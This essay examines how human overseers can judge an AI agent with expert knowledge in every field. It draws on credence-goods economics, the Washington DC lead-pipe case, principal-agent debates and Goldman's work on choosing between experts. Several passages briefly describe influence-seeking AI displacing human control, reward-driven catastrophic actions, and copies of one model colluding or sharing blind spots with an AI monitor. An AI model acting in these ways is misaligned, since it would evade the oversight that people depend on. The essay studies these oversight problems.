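# Judging an AI agent that is expert in every field

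## Why an expert in every field is hard to judge

When one party hands a task to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. A patient and a surgeon are one example, and a city council and the engineering firm it hires are another. In writing on AI, the principal is usually called the overseer, and the agent is a software system that plans and carries out work with little supervision. A principal hires an agent largely because the agent knows more, and since long before AI, that gap in knowledge has made it hard for the principal to tell good work from bad.

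People who can't judge an expert's work can usually rely on someone else who can. A second surgeon can read the same scan, and a rival engineer can check the same drawings. Such a person is a domain peer, someone who knows a field well enough to judge an expert's work in it. An AI agent with expert knowledge of every field disrupts this arrangement because no human is its peer in all of them. The problem is already a practical one. In October 2026, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by a single model.

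Economists call a product or service a credence good when the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one they needed. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973 to search goods, such as shirts, whose quality buyers can judge before purchase, and experience goods, such as meals, whose quality they can judge in use. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repair as an example. If the car runs again, the owner knows that the fault is gone, but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it as well as the new engine on the bill. The seller therefore often still knows more than the buyer after the sale, a point that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) also stress.

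Experts seem to give different advice when the client or a close relative shares their expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Differences in health or in attitudes to surgery could explain some of that gap, but it is also what we would expect if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to people who can question them.

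### Breadth and depth

"Expert in every field" combines two properties, depth and breadth, that cause different problems. A 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), defines depth as how a system compares with human performance on a given task, and breadth as the range of tasks on which it reaches some chosen threshold. The framework has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts the objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that generality is a matter of degree, and their proposal of five levels. The graded view is more useful for oversight, and the natural unit of breadth is the field, since human checkers train by field. Each additional field that a piece of work draws on reduces the number of people who could check all of it, long before anyone would call the agent "general".

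An agent can be hard to judge even if it is only about as good as a solid mid-career professional in each of its fields. If those fields are toxicology, water chemistry, administrative law and public finance, thousands of people could correct any single page of its work, but there may be nobody who could correct the whole. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is easier to judge because it has great depth but almost no breadth, and anyone can see that it wins.

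AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". An agent can meet that description through breadth alone, because it only has to be better than its particular overseer at most of the relevant skills, not better than the best specialist in any of them.

### A plan for the water supply

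Suppose a city's water utility asks an AI agent whether to adopt a new disinfectant meant to leave fewer harmful by-products than the current one. The agent returns a long plan with a chemical analysis, an estimate of the illness avoided, a legal opinion and a budget. Only some of the plan's claims belong to a single profession.

| Claim in the plan | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| At this dose the additive kills the target bacteria | A water chemist, with a microbiologist |
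| The cited studies support the estimate of illness avoided | An epidemiologist |
| The additive complies with the by-products rule | A lawyer who knows water regulation |
| Dosing equipment will cost what the budget says | A cost engineer |
| The cheapest dose that satisfies the rule is also safe for children in old houses | No single specialist |

The last claim depends on all four fields. The law limits the dose, the dose changes how the water affects the pipes, the pipes differ with the age of the housing, and the harm depends on which children drink from which taps. If the harm is serious, replacing pipes may cost more than the additive saves. The claim could be false even if all four specialists honestly approved their own chapters.

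Something similar happened in Washington, DC, in the early 2000s, with people doing the planning. *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* (Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues, 2007) reports that the city's water supply was switched from chlorine to chloramines in anticipation of a federal rule on disinfection by-products. The switch lowered the residual chlorine in the water, which changed the chemical balance at the inner surface of old lead pipes, and lead that had lain there undisturbed began to dissolve. Federal rules required action if more than a tenth of sampled homes exceeded 15 parts per billion. At the peak in early 2004, a tenth of homes exceeded 59 parts per billion. The first rise had been small and within the limit, and nobody recognised it as a warning. Responsibility was divided, as the knowledge was. A branch of the Army Corps of Engineers treated the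 water, a separate authority distributed it, and homeowners were responsible for the last stretch of pipe.

Similar problems have occurred outside Washington. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) describes two North Carolina cities where a new chemical for clearing cloudy water corroded the lead solder in household plumbing, and a Maine housing development where a system for removing arsenic drove lead at the tap above 1,000 parts per billion. In each place, a change that made sense to specialists in one field caused a problem in another field. Even detecting such damage takes knowledge from several fields. In *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines*, Miranda, Kim and colleagues (2006) had to link blood tests, housing age, water source and census data in 7,270 records to report that the switch to chloramines may raise blood lead, though less in newer housing.

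The residents could not judge what they had received, and even in hindsight specialists disagreed about it for some years. Guidotti and colleagues found no correlation between lead in the water and lead in the blood among 107 Washington children, but warned that their data could not establish the relation directly. Renner reports that a later study by Marc Edwards and Dana Best compared infants and toddlers before and after the switch and contradicted the earlier findings. Edwards estimated that at least many hundreds of children were affected.

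### Three cases

The water plan can put its overseer in three different positions.

In case 1, every part of the work has a human peer in its field, and each part can be judged separately. If the city had no old pipes and no awkward interactions, hiring four good reviewers would be enough, though it would take money and time.

In case 2, experts can judge each part of a claim, but no one is expert enough in all the fields involved to judge how the parts combine. The claim about children in old houses is an example, unless the city can find someone who knows regulation, corrosion and child health well enough to follow the whole argument.

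In case 3, there is no human expert who can fully judge even a single part of the work. Suppose the agent invented the compound and predicts that it will decay harmlessly within a day, based on a chain of reactions that no chemist can follow. A chemist might confirm that the prediction is consistent with what is already known, but that is much weaker than confirming that it is true.

One plan can contain all three cases, and claims can move between them. After Washington, a competent reviewer of a new disinfectant presumably asks about lead pipes, so that problem has moved from case 2 toward case 1.

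Even in the harder cases, specialists can rule things out. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, assume that even the best human experts know a single narrow area and cannot verify work that spans several. They note that a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it is not cardiovascular. Similarly, a toxicologist could reject the water plan's dose without understanding its budget. A veto can stop a bad plan, but the absence of vetoes is weaker evidence that a plan is sound, since a fault may lie between the reviewers' fields.

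### Specialisation and the missing reviewer

It would help if more people could review work across fields, but expertise has been getting narrower. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that intellectual labour is now divided so finely that it has become different in kind, which he calls hyperspecialisation. His example is an engineer choosing the shielding for a nuclear reactor. In Nguyen's account of the example (*Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, 2018), the premises come from particle physics, chemists draw inferences from them, and the conclusion belongs to nuclear engineering. Nobody has mastered every step, yet reactors still get built, so human institutions already live with the difficulty the water plan raises.

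The weak point is what philosophers call defeaters, the conditions under which an otherwise good argument fails. Nguyen gives the example of a physical therapist who recommends an exercise for a stiff shoulder. It works, and the patient teaches it to friends without knowing that it helps shoulders stiff from hunching over a laptop, does nothing for those stiff from a car accident, and makes a rare nerve condition worse. The case for chloramines also had a defeater, which concerned the pipes.

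Nguyen thinks this is the most threatening of Millgram's problems, and doubts that clearer explanation between fields would solve it. Outsiders who grasp another field's concepts still don't know the exceptions, and may feel more in control than they are. He suggests borrowing a habit from programmers, who build modules that exchange a few well-specified results and hide their internal workings. For example, a laboratory that tests blood samples and returns one number, with a list of possible errors, leaves the hospital far less to misunderstand. An AI agent that reasons through chemistry, law and cost together won't necessarily produce separate results like this, so its overseer would have to require them.

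Millgram's suggestions include training people in more than one field. That works for pairs of fields that meet often, but there are too many other combinations to cover. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs, and larger combinations add many more. Lumsden and Ulatowski's *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment* uses the term "parallel hyperspecialisation" for one person having several specialisms at the same time. An AI agent expert in every field would be the extreme case, and it might well notice the lead pipes when a committee of specialists would not. But Nguyen observes that an adviser trained in two fields helps only with the argument at hand and leaves everyone else as exposed as before. The agent's breadth is therefore most useful on questions that span fields, where the overseer has the fewest people to ask whether it is right.

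Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, finds this picture of human expertise too bleak, since outsiders can learn enough of a field's language to talk with its experts, and experts can learn to explain their judgments. Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, adds that neighbouring disciplines develop simplified common languages and that tools such as game theory are used across many fields, though he also thinks that reliance on opaque machines is making the problem worse. These replies narrow case 2 but don't eliminate it. Douglas herself counts epidemiologists and toxicologists among the experts whose success is hardest to judge from results, and the water plan needs both. An overseer can also fail earlier, by not knowing which expert to consult. Lumsden and Ulatowski ask whether a geophysicist, a structural engineer or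 a geologist should judge if Auckland's Sky Tower would survive a great earthquake, and admit that a layperson may not know. A utility changing its disinfectant could as easily fail to think of calling a corrosion specialist.

### Where institutions find their checkers

Organisations have long supervised people who know more than their supervisors do. In *Supervising unreliable experts*, the essayist yondonfu lists reporting hierarchies, peer review, red teams (groups whose job is to attack a plan) and retrospectives as methods for this, and considers supervising AI much the same task. The comparison is partly fair, but most of these methods involve a person who knows the field.

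Peer review is the clearest example of how judging an expert falls to peers in the same field. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, following Millgram, describes a university dean who cannot assess a job candidate in another discipline and so relies on the department. The department's members may not read the candidate's work either. They count peer-reviewed publications, which leaves the judgment to referees in the candidate's own sub-field.

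Medical second opinions also rely on one expert to check another. Millgram (2018) remarks in *Are you Serious?* that patients left alone judge their doctors largely by bedside manner, and a second doctor gives them something better to go on. In an audit, a team of experts checks a sample of the work. After the Washington case, federal rules began to require water companies to get approval from their oversight agency, usually the state, before any significant change in treatment. This puts the review at the right point, provided the agency employs someone who understands such changes.

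*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-written research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. If the team failed, the work would stop until they had put the problem right. No one person would have to answer for everything, as long as the team understood all the key aspects between them. This fits case 1 well, but in case 2 a team could pass on every chapter and still miss the claim that joins the chapters, unless the auditors thought to ask about it. The team would need to understand the inner workings of AI models only as well as the industry at large does, which concedes that some parts of the work have no human peer who could judge them.

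Bodkin and colleagues also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human review well before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Even case 1 can fail in practice, because a domain peer may exist but have no time to review the work.

Another AI agent is the obvious substitute for a human overseer, since it has both the breadth of knowledge and the time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that monitoring agents run the same risks as the agents they monitor. The overseer would then have to judge both agents, and may be no better able to judge the second than the first.

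There are three possible ways around this problem. Cross-checking means asking several experts the same question separately and comparing their answers. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes. In an adversarial second opinion, an expert with a reason to find fault criticizes the first expert's work before a judge, who may be a layperson. Verifiable outputs are results that someone can test without expert judgment at the time of testing, such as a proof that a computer can check or a forecast that can be compared with what happens. For the water plan, the expert could predict the lead levels at the taps of the city's oldest houses on a given date, and a laboratory could measure them on that date.

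## Economic models of experts whose customers cannot judge the service

A customer who cannot judge an expert's work may still be able to judge the expert's incentives. Economists have built a theory of expert markets on this idea. Under some conditions, prices or legal rules keep experts honest without anyone checking their work, which would help anyone overseeing an AI agent that has no human peer.

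In 1973, Darby and Karni expected a dishonest seller to prescribe unneeded work until the extra profit no longer made up for the lost customers. Later economists used different assumptions and reached results that seemed to contradict each other. In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that one simple model could reproduce most of these results.

### The basic model

A customer has either a small problem or a big one, and knows the odds of each but not which one it is. A cheap treatment solves only the small problem, while an expensive treatment solves either. Each expert posts a price for each treatment. Customers compare the prices and either choose an expert or stay away. The chosen expert then examines the customer, learns which problem it is, supplies a treatment and sends a bill.

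The expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means supplying the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one. Overtreatment means supplying the expensive treatment to someone who needs only the cheap one. Overcharging means supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Customers discover undertreatment because they still have the problem. If the problem is gone, they can't tell honest service from overtreatment or overcharging. Overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the expert, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that fear of it can lead people to postpone repairs or avoid experts altogether.

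The most profitable fraud depends on what customers can observe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customers pay only if the car runs and never see the repair. The garage would make the small repair and bill for the large one, because making the large repair would cost more and add nothing to the bill. If customers can identify the repair, perhaps because they ask for the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for a repair it didn't make, but it may sell a new engine to someone who needed only an adjustment.

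Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that all three frauds disappear, at no cost, if three conditions hold. First, customers must be alike, with the same odds of a big problem and the same benefit from a solution. Second, they must be committed, meaning they accept the recommended treatment once the expert has examined them. Third, the market needs either treatment verifiability or liability. With verifiability, customers can see and prove which treatment they received, so the expert can't bill for a different one. With liability, the expert must solve the problem, so undertreatment is impossible.

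### A worked example

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses specific numbers in the model. Half of all customers have the big problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one nothing. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and the cheap one 2. Customers who stay away get 1.6. Four experts compete for four customers, and all prices are whole numbers. If every customer received the right treatment, the average cost would be 4, leaving an average gain of 6 for customer and expert to share.

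Without any rules, an expert earns most by always supplying the cheap treatment and charging the higher posted price. Customers expect this. They know the cheap treatment will work half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average, and they will come only if the price leaves them at least 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, so customers will pay at most 3. The treatment costs the expert 2, so 3 is also the lowest price that makes a profit. At that price, the customer gains 5 − 3 = 2 and the expert gains 3 − 2 = 1.

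Half of the possible 6 is lost to everyone, including the expert, because customers with the big problem pay for a treatment that does nothing for them. An expert would gladly supply the right treatment at a higher price, but can't make customers believe that promise.

The market can also collapse entirely. If a solved problem were worth 7 instead of 10, the cheap treatment would be worth 3.5 on average, and no price that covers its cost would leave the customer with the 1.6 they get by not trading. Nobody would trade, even though honest service would have produced an average gain of 3.

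Treatment verifiability changes the outcome because the expert must charge the price of the treatment the customer received. The expert then prefers the treatment with the higher mark-up, which is its price minus its cost. With prices of 3 and 8, the mark-ups are 1 and 2, so every customer gets the expensive treatment. With prices of 4 and 7, the cheap treatment has the higher mark-up, so every customer gets that one. With prices of 3 and 7, both mark-ups are 1, so the expert gains nothing by lying. Customers can work this out from the price list without knowing anything about engines or medicine. They pay 5 on average for a solution worth 10, so they gain 5.

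Competition favours an honest price list, with equal mark-ups on both treatments. An expert who always supplies the expensive treatment can't profitably charge less than 7, which leaves the customer a gain of at most 3. An expert who always supplies the cheap treatment can offer a gain of at most 2. Both lose their customers to an expert with equal mark-ups, who can offer more.

Under liability, customers can't see what the expert did, but they know the treatment will work. They also know the expert will always charge the higher price, so they look only at that price. Competition pushes it down to 5, at which the expert loses 1 on each big problem and earns 3 on each small one, for an average profit of 1. This is a form of insurance, in which customers with small problems subsidise those with big ones. The expert would bear the extra cost of any overtreatment.

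| Rule | Price paid | Treatment supplied | Customer's average gain | Expert's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Always the cheap one | 2 | 1 |
| Treatment verifiability | 3 or 7 | The right one | 5 | 1 |
| Liability | 5 | The cheapest that works | 5 | 1 |

The expert gains 1 only because prices are whole numbers, and finer prices would bring the gain close to zero. In a market with both rules, only overtreatment can still be profitable, and only if the mark-up is higher on the expensive treatment than on the cheap one. Taxi fares come close to removing this incentive because a fixed charge at the start of each ride makes short trips relatively profitable, so the driver has less reason to take a longer route.

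Because customers differ, a seller with market power can treat them differently. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, find that such a seller gives some customers more advice than others. If customers differ mainly in how much the right service is likely to cost, some receive more service than they need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report that if customers differ in how much they value a solution, the result is undertreatment instead.

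The commitment assumption often fails too, because customers can refuse treatment after hearing the diagnosis. Suppose the example had only one expert, who added 4 to each cost and charged 6 and 10. Customers would still gain 2 on average, so they would come. But a customer who then learned that the problem was big would be charged 10 for a service worth 10, and would do better to leave and take the 1.6. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Fong and colleagues in which this freedom to refuse can cause a lone expert to overtreat or undertreat again. Customers who can refuse can also seek second opinions, which economists model separately. These problems would matter more for AI if only a few companies could supply an agent with enough breadth.

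### Recognising the treatment and establishing failure

Customers can infer honesty from equal mark-ups only if they know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption. It is even stronger for an AI agent, because the fee goes to the company that runs the agent, while the agent's own leanings come from its training. An overseer would have to know, for example, that training had not rewarded long, confident plans more than short ones that advise the city to change nothing, and no price list would show that.

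In Erlei's analysis, if customers could see that an expert aimed to maximise the total gain of both parties, they could rule out undertreatment and overtreatment without any rule. The predicted gains would again be 5 and 1. An AI company could publish such an aim, but customers would then need some assurance that the agent pursued it.

Verifying a treatment also requires someone who can recognise it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that many car owners can tell an oil filter from an air filter, or that many dental patients know whether they got a root canal and a crown or just the crown. Suppose the water utility from the earlier example asks its AI agent for a thorough study of corrosion in the city's old pipes and receives something that looks like one. Computer logs could show which data the agent read and which calculations it ran, much as restorers of historic cars photograph each step.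 The utility would still need a corrosion specialist to judge whether those steps amounted to a thorough study.

The utility can hire that specialist in case 1, where each part of the work has a human peer. In case 2, it most needs the combined analysis of chemistry, law, housing and child health, and perhaps nobody would recognise a complete one. In case 3, even a single part could be an imitation that no human would detect.

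Under liability rules, nobody has to understand the expert's method, but someone has to establish that the work failed. This is difficult even with cars. A poor repair may hold for months, and a guarantee long enough to catch it will also cover breakdowns with other causes and give the owner less reason to take care of the car. In medicine, the right treatment sometimes fails, courts can't measure pain, and both patient and doctor may have reasons to misreport the result. After Washington's lead problem, specialists disagreed for years about how much it had harmed children, so a court would have had to wait for them or decide without them.

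The basic model makes the optimistic assumption that customers always find out whether their problem is solved. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts this with a second definition of a credence good, under which buyers know what they want but never observe whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. Much of an AI agent's work could be of this second kind. For example, residents can't taste lead in their water, so they might never notice undertreatment, the one fraud that customers in the basic model always discover.

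Liability is still the more promising of the two rules for an agent with very broad expertise, provided the result can be measured within a reasonable time. An overseer can read a lead measurement even if they can't follow the corrosion argument. Liability also requires someone who can pay for failures, which in practice would be the company behind the agent or the organisation using it.

Monitoring an expert's reports more closely doesn't necessarily help the client. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models a single expert whose treatments are verifiable and who, with some probability, has to disclose the true result of a diagnostic test. Raising that probability generally doesn't benefit the client as long as the expert sets the prices. Once monitoring is strong enough, the expert chooses a fully informative test but charges so much that the client gains nothing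 from the visit. If a regulator sets the prices instead, total welfare is highest when the expert earns the same margin on each treatment and there is full disclosure.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Another remedy, which Darby and Karni had already discussed, is to have one expert diagnose the problem and another treat it. A doctor who earns nothing from selling drugs has no financial reason to prescribe too many. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think this works well where the two jobs are easy to divide, as with prescribing and selling medicines. It works badly in surgery and car repair, where the second expert would have to repeat much of the diagnosis. As Darby and Karni put it, repairs are easier "while the transmission or belly is open". Economists call the saving from doing two jobs together an economy of scope.

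Suppose that in the worked example treatments are verifiable, but the mark-ups are unequal and every customer gets the expensive treatment at a price of 7. The customer gains 3 and the expert gains 1, for a total of 4 when 6 was possible. An independent diagnosis would recover the missing 2, so it is worth paying for only if it costs less than 2.

Separating diagnosis from treatment has another advantage when diagnosis takes effort that the customer can't see. An expert with equal mark-ups has no reason to lie, but also little reason to diagnose carefully. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, study this problem when payment can depend only on the customer's own report of the outcome. With a single expert, the best result is always achievable if nobody minds delay. It becomes harder to achieve as people grow less patient, because a customer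 whose cheap treatment fails has to wait for the expensive one. With separate contracts for diagnosis and treatment, the best result is always achievable.

Economies of scope are the main reason to use an AI agent that is expert in every field. An agent that notices the lead pipes while working on the water chemistry is also well placed to choose the dose, estimate the cost of new pipes and check the legal limit. If the utility gives the diagnosis to one agent and the design to another, the second agent must either repeat the first one's reasoning or take it on trust. A similar division of responsibility helped cause the trouble in Washington. So separating diagnosis from design tends to do the most harm on questions where breadth is most useful.

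A cheaper form of separation would let one agent both diagnose the problem and design the plant, but have an unconnected firm build it. The agent would then not profit from recommending unnecessary construction, but it could still make mistakes in the design. Using two copies of the same model would achieve less. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer warn that separation fails if the two experts can collude, and two copies could share a bias even without colluding.

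### Are more capable agents worse for their principals?

The theory of credence goods is part of principal-agent theory. An agency rent is what an agent gains at the principal's expense because their interests differ and the principal can't fully monitor the agent. The principal's loss can be much larger than this rent. In the worked example without rules, customers lose 3 compared with honest service, while the expert gains nothing extra. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. The paper applies the term to a supervising AI that hands subtasks to specialised ones, which is one way to build an agent that covers many fields.

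In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) regards principal-agent economics and the common law of agency as robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise. The fullest argument about whether principal-agent theory is reassuring began with two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one, society gets better and better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, and drifts away from what people actually want. In the other, influence-seeking AI systems spread until humans suddenly lose control.

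The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, reads this as a prediction of enormous agency rents and losses. He objects that nothing he knows of in a very large literature supports it. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent could be, yet the resulting rents and losses are typically modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing people to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better. He concludes that those who think AI is different bear the burden of argument.

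Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that advisers have sometimes deposed child rulers, a kind of failure that economists' models of agency leave out. A commenter answered that the relevant comparison is with adult rulers. If advisers depose them just as often, the gap in wisdom between adviser and ruler may not be what matters.

The young king also differs from an overseer whose agent has no peers, because a royal court contains other adults who understand taxes and armies and can judge the regent even if the child can't. Hanson lists conditions that make agency harder, including information hidden from other agents as well as from the principal, unusual agents, and agents who can easily coordinate. An AI agent with unmatched breadth could meet all three, since no human expert sees everything it sees, few substitutes exist,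 and copies of one model may coordinate easily. Hanson may be right that intelligence alone doesn't make agents more costly, but breadth could still do so for the reasons he lists.

Christiano replied that Hanson had misread him. Christiano expects agency rents of an ordinary size, but thinks that AI systems could accumulate them and become a rival to humanity. People might be richer while their share of influence over the future shrank, much as China's rise can make Americans richer and still worry them. People would be worse off in absolute terms only if the rivalry led to conflict. On this account, the worst damage happens outside the delegated task, so a theory of rents explains little of it.

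Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, then searched the literature extensively and consulted contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Takuro Yamashita, a microeconomist, told them that economists could build such models but rarely need them for the questions they ask. When a firm exploits a careless customer, for example, the firm is the principal, so the principal is the more intelligent party. The thousands of papers behind Hanson's argument therefore contain very little about a weak principal with a much more capable agent.

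A second gap is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if the principal can't see which one it takes. Carlier and Davidson asked Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist, about an example loosely based on one in a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way of doing so is a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett replied that such a model is easy to write down, and that economists may have paid it little attention because the disaster follows so directly. He warned against taking the model's absence from the literature as evidence that such a disaster couldn't happen.

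Hanson replied in the comments that in ordinary agency relationships, the principal is unaware of many things. He argued that if models without unawareness explained real cases badly, economists would have had every reason to add it. In his view, people who worry about AI should therefore either show that AI's unawareness problem differs in kind or scale, or build the missing models themselves. He also said the complaint that economic models are brittle could be made about any theory. Carlier and Davidson still see some use for the theory, and expect new models to help estimate the rents AI agents could earn. Complex tasks would push rents up, and competition between easily copied agents would push them down.

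The worked example supports some of Hanson's optimism. Even without rules, customers foresee the fraud, so they never average less than the 1.6 they could get by staying away. But if a lone expert posts prices of 3 and 7, a customer may wrongly take this as a sign of honesty even though the treatment isn't verifiable. The expert then supplies the cheap treatment every time and bills 7. The customer averages 5 − 7 = −2, which is worse than staying away, and the expert makes 5. The mistaken belief has turned a modest loss into a large agency rent. The damage is still limited because no treatment in the model does any harm, but an action like the chemical reaction in the carbon dioxide example has no such limit.

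Overseers can therefore reasonably be optimistic if they know how an agent might fail them, can refuse its services and have other suppliers to choose from. A cleverer agent doesn't necessarily change that. But each field that the agent knows and the overseer doesn't is likely to add possibilities that the overseer is unaware of. Although Hanson is right that unawareness is common, the Washington pipes, a case involving human experts, show that common unawareness can do serious harm.

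### When checking costs more than the work

The models above concern what a customer can observe or foresee. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) also considers the cost of having people verify the work, which depends on human time and experience. It compares this with the cost of automating the task, which falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and uses the two costs to divide work into four zones.

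| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues count AI work as productive only if people can verify it. The economy's capacity for measurable work is L = T + sA, where T is human working time, A is the amount of AI labour and s is the share of that labour that people have the resources to verify. Suppose humans contribute 10 units and AI agents 100, of which a fifth is verifiable, for a total of 30. If AI labour doubles but the verifiable share falls to a tenth, the total is still 30, while unverified work grows from 80 units to 180. Unverified work uses up resources, but because it looks like good work, the problems it causes may stay hidden for some time. A company may deploy it anyway, because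 the company keeps the savings and shares the risk with everyone else.

Their model also covers principals who are experts themselves. Someone may recognise good work on sight but be unable to write a contract that requires it, because the standards are hard to put into words. An expert also can't judge the work of a hundred agents at once, even if they can judge the output of one.

The supply of capable checkers could also shrink. Catalini and colleagues measure checking capacity as hours multiplied by accumulated experience, and people gain much of that experience through routine junior work. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If those workers never become senior specialists, some fields will have fewer domain peers in twenty years, and work now in case 1 could move into case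 2 or 3. Senior experts may speed this up by recording what they know as training data for the systems that replace them.

Part of the bottleneck follows from how Catalini and colleagues define their terms. Once a computer can perform a check, such as running a test on a piece of software, they count it as execution, not human verification, so the verification that remains is scarce almost by definition. How much work is left for humans to verify is an empirical question that depends on how many machine checks people invent. The framework also treats verification mainly as a matter of cost, which suits case 1 better than case 3, where even unlimited human time may not be enough.

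Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI, and so avoid the human bottleneck, is a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because an agent and its AI auditor may have the same blind spots. They put more hope in companies that accept liability for AI work and charge for doing so. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports Catalini's view that the firms best able to understand and underwrite these risks will be the ones that profit.

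Such a firm could insure the water plan without understanding all of the chemistry, and lead measurements at the tap could help settle a claim. But to set a sensible premium, it would want to know how often similar plans had failed. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard incident reports and records that auditors can examine. A plan that combines several fields in a new way may have no similar cases to learn from, and the insurer would then need its own expert opinion.

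## Philosophical accounts of how a layperson can choose between experts

Like the utility, an insurer that wants its own expert opinion on the water plan must choose an adviser without being able to judge the advice. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In papers of 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople trust experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that they may still have good grounds for thinking that an expert has such reasons.

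In Goldman's standard case, a novice hears two experts disagree and has no time to become an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He calls a statement esoteric if only insiders can assess it and exoteric if outsiders can check it too. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric. For most of a utility's board, the claim that an additive leaves a stable coating inside lead pipes is esoteric, while the claim that a laboratory found 9 parts per billion of lead in a certain kitchen is exoteric, at least if the board trusts the laboratory.

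Since novices can't assess the esoteric steps, Goldman looks for evidence about the experts themselves. He discusses five sources: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of "meta-experts" who rate or certify them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He had rival human specialists in mind, but an overseer may face a single AI agent that spans every field, which changes how useful each source is.

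### When agreement is evidence

It seems obvious that an opinion becomes more credible as more experts share it. Goldman shows that this isn't always so. Suppose an adviser, X, tells the utility that a dose is safe. The weight of this opinion depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that X would approve the dose if it were safe, divided by the chance that X would approve it if it were unsafe. Multiplying the utility's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If a second adviser, Y, also approves, the ratio for both opinions together is:

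P(X approves | safe) / P(X approves | unsafe) × P(Y approves | X approves, safe) / P(Y approves | X approves, unsafe)

The second fraction represents the evidence Y adds to X's. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the fraction equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. The extreme case is a follower who believes whatever a guru believes, but a reflector may sometimes disagree with X.

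For example, suppose the utility starts with even odds that the dose is safe, and X approves 80% of safe doses and 20% of unsafe ones. X's approval has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the dose is safe from 50% to 80%. The effect of Y's approval then depends on how Y reached it.

| Second adviser | Approves after X if the dose is safe | Approves after X if it is unsafe | What Y adds | Probability that the dose is safe |
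|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats X every time | 100% | 100% | × 1 | 80% |
| Follows X 60% of the time, right or wrong | 60% | 60% | × 1 | 80% |
| Catches some of X's mistakes | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | 86% |
| Works independently and is as accurate as X | 80% | 20% | × 4 | 94% |

A majority can therefore have the weaker evidence. If X and ten faithful followers call the dose safe, while two independent advisers as accurate as X call it unsafe, the odds that it is safe are 4 to 16. Eleven of the thirteen advisers approve the dose, but it has only a 20% chance of being safe. Goldman similarly denies that a novice should side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

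He describes two ways Y's agreement with X can be evidence that X is right. Y may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as another experiment. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for flaws in them, and found them sound. A second copy of the same AI model shares the first one's biases, so it does neither very well and belongs near the top of the table. A model from another company belongs further down, and how far depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

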